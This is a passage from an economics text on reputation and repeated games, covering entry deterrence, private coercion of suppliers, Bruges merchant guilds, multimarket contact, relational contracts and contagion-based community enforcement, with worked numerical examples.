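Most incumbents have some contests that other entrants see and some that other entrants don't. Suppose the feared incumbent, with a belief of 0.6, has two markets left. A tough entrant has come into the first, and an ordinary one is considering the second. If the incumbent fights, it loses 1 in the first market and keeps the second, which is worth 2, for a total of 1. If it gives way, it loses nothing now, but with probability q the second entrant hears about it and comes in, so the incumbent expects 2(1 − q). It therefore fights only if the leak probability q is above one half.

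The incumbent earns 2 if the concession is certain to stay secret, 1.2 if q is 0.4, and 1 if q is 0.5 or more. A higher q therefore lowers its earnings until the incumbent would rather fight, and further increases have no effect. If ten ordinary entrants are still to come and one leak would reach all of them, the incumbent stands to lose 20, so it fights whenever q is above 0.05.

The incumbent has most reason to fight early in a long series of contests, when many later entrants are likely to hear about it. It has less to lose by conceding quietly in a remote market or near the end of the series, especially to a rival that will not leave anyway. Later entrants who know this should not conclude from a run of well-publicised price wars that the incumbent always fights.

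The leak probability q also affects what the first entrant does. Suppose the first entrant is ordinary and believes with probability 0.3 that the incumbent is a fighter. If q is below one half, an ordinary incumbent will not fight, so the first entrant expects a fight with probability 0.3 and comes in. If q is above one half, an ordinary incumbent is willing to fight to deter the second entrant. The probability of a fight rises to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so the first entrant stays out, and is worse off because the second entrant is more likely to see what happens.

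A player who wants a reputation for toughness therefore has more reason to be aggressive when others are watching, so an entrant, unlike the jam producer, would rather have no witnesses. States that make threats in public face similar pressure to carry them out. The choice is harder for a player who is also watched by people it hopes to attract.

Publicity makes the incumbent more willing to fight, but it does not always lead to more fighting. If all the entrants are ordinary and the line is long, the incumbent never has to carry out its threat. In the example with one tough entrant in five, publicity leads to a price war in a fifth of the contests, whereas an ordinary incumbent in isolation would have fought none. The losses can be larger still when both sides want to look tough. In *Repeated Contests with Commitment Types* (Barbieri and Serena, 2025), each contestant might be committed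 to fighting "all-in", and ordinary contestants do the same in early contests to intimidate later rivals. While several of them do this, their combined effort may exceed the value of the prize.

### Opponents who also have a future

The entrants in these models mostly come once, and they cannot help or harm one another. An opponent that expects to be around for years might accept a loss now to win better treatment later, or refuse to yield because it fears that yielding would bring a worse response. A strong player facing one such opponent can still do very well if it is much more patient than the opponent. Evans and Thomas showed in 1997 that the strong player can imitate a type that expects a particular sequence of replies and punishes the k-th departure from it for k periods. This gets it close to the best payoff that leaves the opponent with its guaranteed minimum.

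Ghosh (2008), in *Reputation with Multiple Opponents, and Commitment Bias in Voting*, finds that this result generally fails when several long-lived opponents affect one another as well as the strong player. However patient it is, the strong player does much worse in some equilibria, and in some games it can get no more than its guaranteed minimum. This remains true even if it can announce at the start which type it claims to be. The result fails because the opponents can punish one another as well as the strong player. In one of Ghosh's examples, a firm competes with two others that also share a tiny side market, which gives each of those two something to withhold if the other stops cooperating with it.

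Ghosh's result does not apply if the strong player is in effect playing a separate game with each opponent, so that no opponent's payoff depends on what another does and the strong player's conduct in one game reveals nothing about its type in the others. The strong player can then get close to the best possible payoff against each opponent. Patience alone is therefore not enough for the opponents to resist it.

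## Coercion in private, conciliation in public

The supermarket chain can squeeze the jam producer in private while treating the bakery fairly in public. Whether it benefits from this strategy depends on the leak probability q and the number of victims. The strategy works less well once partners expect it.

### What a squeeze costs

A simple model illustrates the choice. Suppose a central player has N partners, each of which brings in a profit of v per period while it stays. In a single period, the central player coerces k of them and gains g from each, and those k partners then leave permanently. The other partners learn of each act of coercion with independent probability q, and if they learn of even one, they all leave permanently too.

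A departing partner takes away v in every later period, which is worth δ/(1−δ) × v today. The central player loses its k victims for certain. The chance that nothing leaks is (1−q)ᵏ, so with probability 1 − (1−q)ᵏ it also loses the other N − k partners. Coercion pays if the gain exceeds the expected loss:

kg > δ/(1−δ) × v × [k + (N−k)(1 − (1−q)ᵏ)].

Take N = 21, δ = 0.9, v = 1 and g = 20, so that each departure costs the central player 9. Squeezing a single victim is profitable if 20 > 9 × (1 + 20q), which requires q to be below about 0.061. If the chain puts q at 0.02 for the jam producer and at 0.9 for the bakery, the expected cost of squeezing is 12.6 for the producer and 171 for the bakery. The chain therefore squeezes the producer and pays the bakery on time.

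The number of victims matters as much as q. If q is 0.1 for every partner, the figures are:

| Victims | Gain | Chance of at least one leak | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 27 |
| 5 | 100 | 41% | 104 |
| 6 | 120 | 47% | 117.3 |
| 10 | 200 | 65% | 154.5 |
| 21 | 420 | 89% | 189 |

A player benefits overall from coercing ten partners at once, but not from coercing only one. Coercing the first adds 27 to the expected loss because it puts twenty good relationships at risk. Coercing the tenth adds only about 7, because by then the news is more likely than not to get out anyway, a second leak does no further damage, and fewer unharmed partners remain to be lost.

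The loss can never exceed 189, the value of all 21 partners, so coercing ten of them would be worthwhile for the central player even if the news were certain to spread. Linked dealings generally have this weakness when a player can misbehave in many of them at once. In this example, publicity protects partners only if the central player cannot coerce many of them. The chain has power only over suppliers that depend on it. If five of the 21 do, a q of 0.1 protects all five, but if nine do, q has to be above about 0.24.

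Most of the assumptions may make coercion look less profitable than it is. The model treats leaks as independent, but if the only risk is that someone finds a file listing every victim, the chance of exposure stays at 10% however many victims there are, and coercing just two partners is profitable. If partners come back after five periods, coercing one partner is profitable for q up to about 0.22. If only half of the other partners react to the news, the expected loss from coercing one partner at q = 0.1 drops from 27 to 18, which is less than the gain. Two other assumptions make coercion look more profitable, since the model leaves out courts and lets the central player keep every partner that has only become suspicious.

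### Foreign merchants in Bruges

Rulers of medieval trading cities faced a similar choice. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds let rulers credibly promise safety to foreign traders. A later account, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, points out that a ruler could seize one merchant's goods, or refuse him protection, without doing the same to other merchants.

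In their model, the city taxes trade and pays for the merchants' protection. Total trade grows with the number of merchants up to a maximum, where gaining or losing one merchant makes no difference to the city's income. The v of a single merchant is then close to zero. If only the victims stay away, the city can cheat a few merchants at almost no cost. If each victim also warns, say, five friends, the city loses six times as many merchants, but they are still few and worth almost nothing to it.

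A guild that tells every merchant about the abuses it discovers changes this, even if it often fails to discover them. In the model, the chance of discovery need only be at least as large as the share of merchants cheated. If the city cheats a twentieth of them, it saves a twentieth of its protection costs and runs at least a one-in-twenty risk of losing all its trade. The city then does better by staying honest if the cost of protection is no more than δ/(1−δ) times the tax left after that cost. At δ = 0.9, a city that spends 9 on protecting goods worth 100 needs a tax of only 10. Cheating more merchants does not help the city, because the risk grows at least as fast as the gain. The illustration with 21 partners fails the equivalent test, since coercing a partner brings in 20 and keeping one is worth only 9.

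In 1280, most foreign traders in Bruges moved their business to Aardenburg to protest abuses. They returned after two years of negotiation, and Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The German association in the city, the Kontor, had authority only over the Germans who were there at the time, so it could not stop others from coming to trade during an embargo. In 1284, a group of German towns embargoed Norway, and when Bremen refused to join, the others shut its merchants out of every Kontor. The Germans embargoed Bruges on their own from 1307 to 1309, and this time the city honored its agreement with them.

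Other things may have changed in those thirty years, and the Italians were also more important customers than the merchants of any one small German town. But people clearly knew how the Germans were treated, since a document of 1280 calls the maltreatment of merchants in Bruges "only too well known". Such news protects merchants only if the people who hear it act on it.

Merchants may have good reason not to join an embargo. When some stay away, each one who still comes is worth more to the city, so the city treats him better. Bruges tried to break an embargo in 1358 by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which did not belong to the German league, accepted, while Cologne, a member, refused. *Securing Property Rights* argues that a guild therefore had to be able to punish its own members for trading during an embargo. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation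 and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree. In their version of the model, the guild needs the power to restrict its membership, but it doesn't need to enforce embargoes.

### Partners who expect it

So far, the partners have reacted only after something went wrong. A partner that can work out the central player's incentives may instead refuse to deal with it from the start. King Edward I remarked in 1283 that many merchants avoided England because it did not protect their property well, and that this harmed the whole kingdom.

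In the illustration, honest dealing with one partner is worth 10 to the central player over the whole future. A partner that knows its own q is below 0.061 expects coercion and stays away, so the central player gets nothing from it. The central player would like to raise q, since at 0.07 the partner could trust the central player. This may be why rulers let foreign merchants organise, hold their own courts and elect consuls, even when the merchants could not force them to.

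Anticipation can also hurt a central player whose audiences want opposite things. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) observe in *What is a good reputation?* that it is not obvious what a good reputation would be in that situation. One application of their main model, from *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (2013), is a manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director. She is suited to either finance or marketing work, but the directors do not know which. In every period she does two tasks, and on each she can do pure finance work, pure marketing work or a compromise between them. Her disutility is zero for the work that suits her, c for the compromise and C for the other kind.

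Each director rewards her according to what he expects her to do on both tasks. For each task, he gives 1 if he expects his favourite kind of work, m if he expects a compromise, and 0 if he expects the other director's favourite. Under common observation, both directors see both tasks. Under separate observation, the finance director sees only the first task and the marketing director only the second. With m = 0.8, c = 0.2 and C = 0.5, three of the possible equilibria are:

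| What the manager does | Rewards | Cost | Payoff per period | When it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises on both tasks | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | Common observation, δ at least 1/3 |
| Does the work that suits her, as in one-shot play | 2 | 0 | 2 | Common observation at any δ; separate observation if δ is at most 0.2 |
| Does each director's favourite work on the task he sees | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Separate observation, δ at least 0.5 |

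The general conditions are c ≤ δ(2m − 1) for compromise, C ≥ 2δ/(1−δ) for one-shot play under separate observation, and C ≤ δ for catering to both directors. Common observation sustains the compromise because both directors learn from any lapse what kind of manager she is. One then gives her 2 and the other gives her nothing, which is worse for her than the 2.8 she gets from compromising.

Now suppose that each director sees only one task and expects a compromise. A manager suited to finance can do pure finance work on the first task. This saves her 0.2 and convinces the finance director that she is suited to finance, while the marketing director does not notice. The directors can foresee this, so neither believes that she will compromise.

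A patient manager can't credibly return to doing only the work that suits her, either. If both directors expected that, a finance-minded manager could spend 0.5 once on marketing work, and the marketing director would take her for a marketer. Both directors would then reward her fully from the next period on, and at δ = 0.9 the marketing director's rewards would be worth 18 to her. Each director therefore suspects that she is pleasing the other on the task he cannot see, and gives her 1 instead of 2. She still has to please both, because if she lapsed she would lose one director's entire reward. She spends 0.5 in every period, and her total reward is the same as if she had made no effort. She would be better off if the unfamiliar work took so much effort that nobody expected her to do it.

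The figure of 18 depends on the strong assumption that a director who has made up his mind never changes it, whatever he sees later. Bar-Isaac and Deb concede that this may seem unappealing in practice. They look mainly at equilibria in which the manager does not randomise, but even if she may randomise, she cannot keep up the compromise forever under separate observation. If each director has some chance of seeing the other task, the outcome is a mixture of the two extreme cases.

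In their 2014 published version, Bar-Isaac and Deb likewise find that the agent prefers common observation, and that the agent's second-best choice may be to give up on one audience. In the example, a manager who knows which work suits her would earn 2 by taking rewards only from the director who likes that work, compared with 1.5 from trying to please both directors.

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, studies a similar conflict at credit rating agencies, which want investors to think them credible and the issuers whose securities they rate to think them lenient. In markets with few issuers, the private reputation for leniency can lead an agency to inflate its ratings. Frenkel offers this as an explanation for rating inflation in the markets for mortgage-backed securities and similar products before the financial crisis.

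The directors in this model suffer from what they can't see, as do investors who rely on an inflated rating, but the bakery doesn't suffer when the chain squeezes the jam producer. Bar-Isaac and Deb also consider this second case, in which each audience pays only for its own task. Compromise is still impossible under separate observation, but catering to both audiences can now be the agent's best choice. With the same numbers, catering would earn 1.5, compromise 1.2 and one-shot play 1. Anticipating coercion therefore matters mainly to the partner being coerced. A central player that coerces one partner and conciliates another has little to fear from the second partner's suspicions, unless that partner thinks it may be next.

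### When expecting it does not help

A partner may know exactly how the central player behaves but not whether anyone is watching its own case. Suppose honest treatment is worth 1 to a supplier, coercion is worth −5, and the chain coerces only suppliers nobody watches. A supplier that knows nobody watches it will stay away. If it knows only that one supplier in ten is unwatched, it expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and signs the contract. It would sign as long as fewer than one in six were unwatched. The chain's good treatment of watched suppliers therefore leads unwatched ones to sign contracts under which they are coerced.

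Other partners expect to be coerced but, like the jam producer, have no other customer. The producer's inability to leave also makes coercion less risky for the chain, which can now lose only its other partners. In the illustration, coercing a single partner now stops being profitable at a q of about 0.11, instead of about 0.061. A ruler's own subjects are often in a worse position than foreign merchants because they, too, cannot easily leave.

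Partners can also misjudge q, and overestimating it doesn't protect them, because the central player acts on its own estimate of the risk. If the producer thinks q is 0.1, it calculates that a squeeze would cost the chain 27 for a gain of 20, and feels safe. If the chain knows that q is really 0.03, it expects a cost of only 14.4 and goes ahead. The producer may have overestimated q because it assumed earlier victims would complain, when most of them kept quiet.

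A partner may also have trusted a clean record from which the central player could erase misconduct. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a long-lived player that can erase records of its actions at a low cost. If the player is certain to be opportunistic, it takes the lowest action throughout, even if others are unsure of its exact payoffs. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) has a related result for populations whose members choose which past signals to disclose. When one action is always best within a single period, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma, members who live long enough almost always take it, whereas in standard models a longer life makes cooperation easier. A partner that takes such a record at face value will overestimate how often misconduct comes to light.

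### Separate names

A central player can lower q by using different names. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, ask why people who want to be well thought of would use pseudonyms. One answer they give is that a pseudonym separates audiences that would each disapprove of what the other admires. Mary Ann Evans, who lived with a married man and held unconventional religious views, published her novels as George Eliot, which let readers judge the books without thinking about her private life. Brennan and Pettit add that a pseudonym works best if nobody can tell it is one.

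A pseudonym also protects its user's reputation if a venture fails. Walter Scott was already known for his poetry when he published *Waverley*, his first historical novel, anonymously. If the novel had failed, he could have gone back to poetry with his reputation intact. Similarly, a party that coerces people benefits from a name it can discard, because its victims' complaints attach to that name.

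Suppose the chain buys its jam through a small company that nobody associates with it. Even if the producer complains to every baker in the region, the bakers learn something about the chain only if someone connects the two names. If the producer complains with probability 0.5, and someone then makes the connection with probability 0.1, q is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This is below the threshold of 0.061, so the squeeze is profitable even though half of all victims complain.

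Someone who uses separate names loses what Brennan and Pettit call the compounding effect. They assume that good reputations in two fields reinforce each other, so that the total is the sum of the two plus a multiple of their product. If the reputations are worth 2 and 3 and the multiple is 0.5, they are worth 8 under one name and 5 under two. Splitting a reputation makes sense only if something outweighs this loss, such as an audience that would object to the other activity. Brennan and Pettit write about esteem rather than profit, but a trading firm loses much the same benefit. The jam producer has never heard of the small company and may want to be paid in advance, whereas it might have given the chain credit because of the chain's good name with the bakeries.

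Acting through somebody else is another way to keep audiences apart. Bouvard and Levy (2017), in *Horizontal reputation and strategic audience management*, model a decision maker who tries to influence many people with different biases and whose most useful reputation is an intermediate one. A decision maker who can choose an audience selects a narrower and more like-minded one as reputation works less efficiently. One who can't exclude anyone may gain by delegating to someone who aims at a different audience. Bouvard and Levy connect this with politicians who hand decisions that benefit special interests to independent bodies, and later blame those bodies for being out of touch with voters.

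## Pooling the stakes of several relationships

If the supermarket chain's suppliers all see how it treats the others, it risks losing all their business by squeezing just one. But it may then do best to squeeze many of them at once, as in the example with 21 partners. Whether linked dealings restrain the chain better than isolated ones therefore depends on how the combined gain from squeezing suppliers compares with the combined loss of their business.

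Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, made this comparison for firms that compete with each other in several markets, which is called multimarket contact. Some economists suspected that such firms compete less fiercely, because a price cut in one market could bring retaliation in all the others. Bernheim and Whinston showed that under ideal conditions the number of markets makes no difference.

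Suppose two firms play n identical prisoner's dilemmas at once, each with a temptation g and each worth 1 per period while cooperation lasts. If the firms treat the games separately, each game needs g ≤ δ/(1−δ). If they link the games, so that one defection ends cooperation everywhere, a firm that means to defect will do so in all n games. The constraint becomes

n × g ≤ n × δ/(1−δ),

and the n cancels out. This irrelevance theorem assumes that the games are identical, that payoffs simply add up, that both firms see everything, and that a firm can cheat in every game before its rival reacts. The same arithmetic applies to a central player with n different partners, provided that they all leave when it cheats one of them.

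### Unequal, staggered and interdependent dealings

Let δ be 0.5, so that the future of each dealing is worth 1, and let the temptations to cheat be 0.5 in the first dealing and 1.4 in the second. If the dealings are separate, the central player behaves well in the first, where the future is worth 0.5 more than the temptation, but cheats in the second, where it is worth 0.4 less. If they are linked, cheating in both gains 1.9 but forfeits future dealings worth 2, and cheating only in the second gains 1.4 and forfeits the same 2. The central player therefore behaves well in both, because the 0.5 to spare in the first dealing covers the 0.4 shortfall in the second.

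Linking can also do harm. If the second temptation is 1.6, the total gain from cheating is 2.1, and a central player that expects to lose both dealings will cheat in both. If the dealings were separate, cooperation in the easy one would survive. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, point out that casual readers of the literature might miss this because most discussions stress that linking can sustain full cooperation.

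Timing matters even when the dealings are identical. Suppose the chain buys strawberry jam every summer and marmalade every winter, from two producers, with a temptation of 2 in each deal and a discount factor of 0.7 from one deal to the next. If the producers know nothing of each other, a chain that cheats the strawberry producer loses only its later summer deals, which are worth 0.7² + 0.7⁴ + …, or about 0.96, less than the temptation. If both producers react, the chain also loses the winter deals, and the total loss rises to about 2.33, more than the temptation. The chain cannot cheat the marmalade producer as well, because he will have heard about the summer by the time he is due to deliver.

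Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, dropped the assumption that payoffs add up. He argues that managers' incentives, taxes and imperfect financial markets tend to make each extra unit of profit worth less to a firm than the one before. Suppose the chain has two identical dealings with a temptation of 1.4 each and δ = 0.5, and values each period's total profit at its square root. Two honest dealings are then worth 1.41 per period. If the dealings are isolated, cheating in one raises this period's profit from 2 to 3.4. The chain gains 0.43 in value now and loses 0.41 later, so it cheats. If the dealings are linked, cheating in both gains 0.78 now and loses 1.41 later, so the chain stays honest. The second gain from cheating adds less value than the first, while losing the last source of income lowers that value more than losing one of two.

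### More dealings, more evidence

Noisy signals give partners another reason to link their dealings, one that Hitoshi Matsushima studied in 2001. Suppose two firms meet in several towns and only one of them is ever tempted to cheat. In each town, both firms see the same report on that firm's conduct, and the report is wrong 40% of the time. Let g be 0.5 and δ be 0.9.

With only one town, they might end cooperation after the first bad report. False alarms would then end even an honest relationship so soon that it would be worth about 2.2 over the whole future, instead of 10. Cheating makes a bad report 20 percentage points more likely, so the firm's expected loss from cheating is about 0.39. This is less than the 0.5 it gains, so it cheats.

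With a hundred towns, a single period gives as much evidence as a review of 100 deliveries from the jam producer, and the firms can end cooperation everywhere if fewer than 50 of the reports are good. An honest firm again fails about 2% of the time, and each town is now worth about 8.7. Cheating in one town raises the chance of failure by only 0.17 percentage points, but failure would end cooperation in all hundred towns, so the expected loss is about 1.3 and the firm stays honest. A hundred separate suppliers could also judge the chain after a single period if they shared what they observed.

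These firms see the same reports. If each saw only its own, they would again struggle to start punishing at the same time. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues looked for a strategy that gains from multimarket contact even when reports are private, in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (2016). They started from Ely and Välimäki's belief-free strategy, in which each player keeps the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Playing it separately in each market is an equilibrium, but firms earn no more per market than they would if they met in only one.

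In their alternative, a player begins by cooperating in every market and divides the markets into two groups. Each bad signal from the second group makes punishment somewhat more likely. Bad signals from the first group have little effect unless every signal in that group is bad, when the chance of punishment jumps. The punishment is defection in the second group only. When the groups are large, an honest player almost never produces bad signals throughout the first group, so false alarms there add very little to the chance of punishment. A defection in that group matters only if every other signal in it is also bad, which becomes more likely the more the player defects. The first defection is therefore the hardest to deter, and a rule strict enough to deter it also deters the rest.

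The benefit is small. With two markets, the new strategy never beats the old one. With six markets, g = ℓ = 0.1 and δ = 0.7, it raises the average payoff by between 0.87% and 4.75%, depending on signal accuracy. At δ = 0.9, however, the old strategy mostly does better. Noise also makes linking riskier, because a false alarm in one game can end cooperation in all of them. Montez and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Thomas and Willig in which this loss outweighs the gains from linking when players observe one of the games very imperfectly.

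### One employer and many workers

Two firms that meet in several markets automatically know about all their dealings with each other, but an employer's workers know how the others are treated only if they see it or hear of it. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, modelled a firm that cannot write an enforceable contract about performance. The firm promises each worker a bonus for good work but could refuse to pay once the work is done. Levin calls such an understanding a relational contract, and it holds only if both sides value the future enough to keep it.

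Under bilateral contracts, a worker leaves only if the firm cheats him personally, so every bonus must satisfy its own constraint. Under a multilateral contract, all the workers withdraw their effort if the firm cheats any of them, and only the sum of the constraints matters. Suppose that the work costs one worker 0.5 and the other 1.4 in effort, that each produces a surplus of 1 per period after that cost, and that the firm keeps the surplus. At δ = 0.5, the bonuses of 0.5 and 1.4 raise the same problem as the two unequal dealings above. The firm can credibly promise the larger bonus only under a multilateral contract. (Levin's workers all finish at the same time. He notes that if they took turns, the firm would have a further reason to choose a multilateral contract.)

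A multilateral contract limits only the total that the firm can credibly promise its workers, so they in effect compete for a fixed sum. If the firm measures performance imperfectly, its best scheme is a kind of tournament that awards a prize to at most one worker, even when the workers' results are unrelated.

The firm gains most from a multilateral contract when its workers can easily replace one another. It then loses little by driving one away, so a single worker has little reason to trust its promise. Bruges similarly had little to lose by cheating one foreign merchant.

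Only the firm's stakes are pooled. If the workers in the example each kept 0.7 of the surplus, the first would stand to lose 0.7 by shirking. A loss of 0.5 would be enough to deter him, but the spare 0.2 does nothing to motivate his colleague, who would still need a bonus of 0.7. The firm would not pay that bonus, because it would have only 0.6 of future profit left. Levin argues that unions could therefore help by coordinating the workers' response to a broken promise, but would undo some of that benefit if they also won the workers a larger share.

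A multilateral contract also makes it harder for the firm to change its employment practices. Hewlett-Packard and IBM had a reputation for secure jobs, and their layoffs in the late 1980s and early 1990s caused widespread discontent. Both then relied more on temporary workers. Microsoft employed thousands of "permatemps", many of whom stayed for years and worked on the same projects as regular staff. It gave them orange badges instead of blue ones and excluded them from the company picnic, the social clubs and the basketball courts. Levin explains such practices as a way to set separate expectations, so that regular staff do not see the end of a temporary job as a broken promise to them. The practices also make the two groups less likely to share information about how the firm treats them.

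### How much visibility pooling needs

If neither worker can see how the firm treats the other, a multilateral contract loses its advantage. The firm can withhold one worker's bonus of 1.4, lose only that relationship, whose future is worth 1, and keep the other worker.

Now suppose that if the firm cheats the second worker, the first learns of it with leak probability q and then leaves. Cheating the second worker gains the firm 1.4 and costs it 1 + q, so it pays that worker's bonus if q is at least 0.4. Cheating both workers gains 1.9 and costs 2 whatever q is, so it is never profitable. A leak probability of 0.3 is therefore too low to sustain the second worker's bonus, while 0.4 works as well as full visibility. If the firm had ten workers like the first, a q of 0.04 would be enough. In general, q times the value of the other relationships must cover the shortfall in the weakest one, and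 the pooled constraint must also hold.

The other partners must also act on what they learn. If the first worker hears of only half of all breaches, he must leave after at least 80% of those he hears about. Levin examines a case in which the first worker sees a layoff but cannot tell whether the firm had any choice. He must quit with some probability after every layoff, because otherwise the firm could dismiss the second worker to avoid paying the bonus and claim that it had no choice. With these numbers, and if genuine layoffs are rare, the probability must be about 0.4, so the firm loses its remaining worker after about two in five unavoidable layoffs. If layoffs are common, the firm may do better with separate contracts, even if that means giving up on motivating the second worker.

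### Rewarding suppliers who see only their own dealings

A buyer can make its promises to suppliers more credible by choosing who gets the next order, even if each supplier cannot see how the buyer treats the others. In *The Allocation of Future Business* (Andrews and Barron 2016), a buyer chooses one supplier in each period. The choice is public, but only the buyer and that supplier see the work and the payments. If the buyer breaks a promise to one supplier, it loses only the surplus that supplier would have produced, so it cannot credibly promise a reward larger than that surplus.

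Suppose that there are two suppliers and that effort costs 5, raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.9, and yields 10 if it succeeds. An order then produces an average surplus of 10 × 0.9 − 5 = 4. To make effort worthwhile, a supplier must be better off by 5/0.9, or about 5.56, after a success than after a failure. Both suppliers are able to do the work in 80% of periods, and only one of them in the rest, with each equally likely to be the one. The buyer can get full effort in every period, without ever choosing a supplier that cannot do the work, at these discount factors:

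| What suppliers see | How the buyer chooses between able suppliers | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | By any rule | 0.58 |
| Only their own dealings | Without regard to past results, half the orders each | 0.74 |
| Only their own dealings | The one that succeeded most recently | 0.63 |

The buyer has the whole future surplus of 4 per period at stake in each promise when the suppliers see everything, but only 2 when they do not and each expects half of the orders. Favouring the supplier that succeeded most recently raises that supplier's expected share to about four fifths at the threshold, just when the buyer owes it a reward. This makes up about two thirds of what the buyer loses because the suppliers are isolated from each other. Andrews and Barron prove that if suppliers' productivities do not differ too much, no other rule achieves full effort at a lower δ.

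Failures do not count against a supplier under this rule, because the buyer can punish them through payments instead. Andrews and Barron find similar behaviour in case studies. Toyota gave more business to suppliers that had done well, while Honda responded to poor work with close scrutiny and extra shifts rather than immediately withdrawing its orders. Barron and Powell (2015), in *Policies in Relational Contracts*, extend the idea to other decisions, which a principal may base on past events to make its rewards credible.

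The rule makes the favoured supplier more secure by making the other less secure. At the threshold, the supplier out of favour can expect only about a fifth of the future surplus, so the buyer would lose little by breaking a promise to that supplier before its next success. The rule gives no protection to a supplier that the buyer never intends to use again.

### Airlines, hotels and laboratory games

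Most field evidence concerns rival firms that meet in several markets. Ciliberto and Williams (2014), in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, estimated how far American airlines take each other's profits into account when they set fares. Carriers that met on few routes did not cooperate, while those that met on many coordinated their fares almost perfectly. Additional contact mattered only where contact was low or moderate, as one would expect if carriers that already meet on many routes have enough at stake to deter price cuts.

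Fernández and Marín (1998), in *Market Power and Multimarket Contact*, tested the more specific prediction that firms shift market power from some of their shared markets to others, and found support for it among Spanish hotels. This is closer to a test of pooled constraints than a finding that prices are high wherever rivals often meet would be.

Other studies, including William Evans and Ioannis Kessides's 1994 work on airlines, are also consistent with weaker competition among firms that meet often. Montez and colleagues caution that the cause is hard to establish from such data. Firms choose which markets to enter, and whatever draws the same firms to the same places may also affect prices there.

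Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning partners at random. In *Multigame Contact* (2024), the published version of the 2021 work, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues had students play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at the same time, with either the same partner in both or a different partner in each. Mutual cooperation earned 135 points and mutual defection 60. Defecting on a cooperator earned 216 in the hard game and 144 in the easy one. In theory, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.52 in the hard game alone and 0.11 in the easy game alone, but if players link the games, 0.38 is enough for cooperation in both. At δ = 0.5, having the same partner in both games should therefore make cooperation possible in the hard game.

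In sessions with 436 students, Laferrière and colleagues found no increase in overall cooperation. Students with a single partner did link the games, but this made more pairs cooperate in both and more pairs defect in both, and the two effects cancelled out. In a follow-up, 128 students played the hard game first in each round and saw the result before playing the easy one. This lowers the pooled threshold to 0.06, because a student whose partner defects in the hard game can respond by defecting in the easy game of the same round, so a defector can exploit a cooperating partner in at most one of the two games. Overall cooperation still did not rise. After both players cooperated in the hard game, a student was about 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the easy one if the partner was the same, and 11 points more likely if the partner was different. In theory, players who link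 their games never have to carry out the threat, but these students often did.

Several earlier experiments found somewhat more cooperation with multimarket contact, and one found no effect. Yang, Kawamura and Ogawa reported a negative effect in *Experimental Multimarket Contact Inhibits Cooperation* (2016), but they compared people who played one game with people who played two. Montez and colleagues object that the second game also made the task more complicated, which alone could have reduced cooperation.

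The Lausanne students' habit of linking games is only partly reassuring when a central player has many partners. A student who faced the same partner twice knew about every defection and had suffered it personally. The bakery would first have to find out that its customer had squeezed the jam producer, and then give up that profitable customer even though the squeeze had cost the bakery nothing.

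## Punishment when players see only their own dealings

The bakery could end up punishing the supermarket chain without ever hearing about the jam producer. Suppose the producer, after being squeezed by the chain, starts to cheat everyone it deals with, each of its victims does the same, and eventually one of them cheats the chain. The victims don't need to know who started the cheating. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that the threat of such a breakdown can keep a community honest even when its members know only their own experience.

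### How one defection spreads

In the basic model, N players pair off at random each period to play the prisoner's dilemma. They do not recognise one another, and each sees only its current partner's action. Under the contagion strategy, a player cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against every later partner.

In a group of four, it is possible to trace every consequence of a defection. *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) reports an experiment in which two cooperators earn 25 each, two defectors earn 10 each, and a defector earns 30 from a cooperator, who gets 5. A player who defects in the first period earns 5 more than she would by cooperating. In the second period she meets her victim again with probability one third, and both get 10. Otherwise she earns another 30 from one of the two remaining players while her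 victim defects on the other, and from then on all four defect. At δ = 0.95, defecting earns her about 239 over the whole future, compared with 500 from steady cooperation. Contagion deters her if δ is at least 0.443. The threshold would be 0.25 if everyone saw every action, and 0.5 if only her victim punished her.

In a large population, the number of defectors roughly doubles each period at first, because defectors rarely meet each other. Half the players have switched to defecting after nine or ten periods in a population of 1,000, and after ten more in a population of a million. If the temptation g is 0.5, contagion deters a first defection when δ is at least about 0.89 among 1,000 players, or about 0.945 among a million. A thousandfold increase in population therefore only requires halving 1 − δ, the rate at which players discount the future. Wolitzky explains that, in general, contagion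 works if (1 − δ) × log N is small enough.

A player who has just seen its first defection may be unwilling to defect in turn. If it is patient and thinks that nearly everyone else is still cooperating, it may do better to keep cooperating for a while and slow the spread of defection. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by weakening the punishment until a player who has seen only cooperation is just indifferent between starting a breakdown and continuing to cooperate. Defecting becomes more attractive as more of the others defect, so a player who has seen a defection, and therefore knows that the breakdown has begun, prefers to defect. The players can weaken the punishment by restarting cooperation after certain outcomes of a public lottery, or by splitting the game into interleaved ones, as Sekiguchi did for two players.

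These breakdowns end, so an occasional mistake does little harm. But mistakes must be rare across the whole population. If each player makes a mistake once every 10,000 periods, a group of ten makes one about every 1,000 periods, while a group of a million makes about 100 every period.

Contagion is also harder to arrange outside the prisoner's dilemma. A customer who gets one shoddy product from a stranger will expect the next seller to deliver good work, so he will want to keep buying. In 2019, Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz solved this problem for some games by having players ignore any defection during a long opening phase and punish only afterwards. A customer who then sees a defection can believe that defection began long ago and has already spread to most sellers.

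### A few players who always defect

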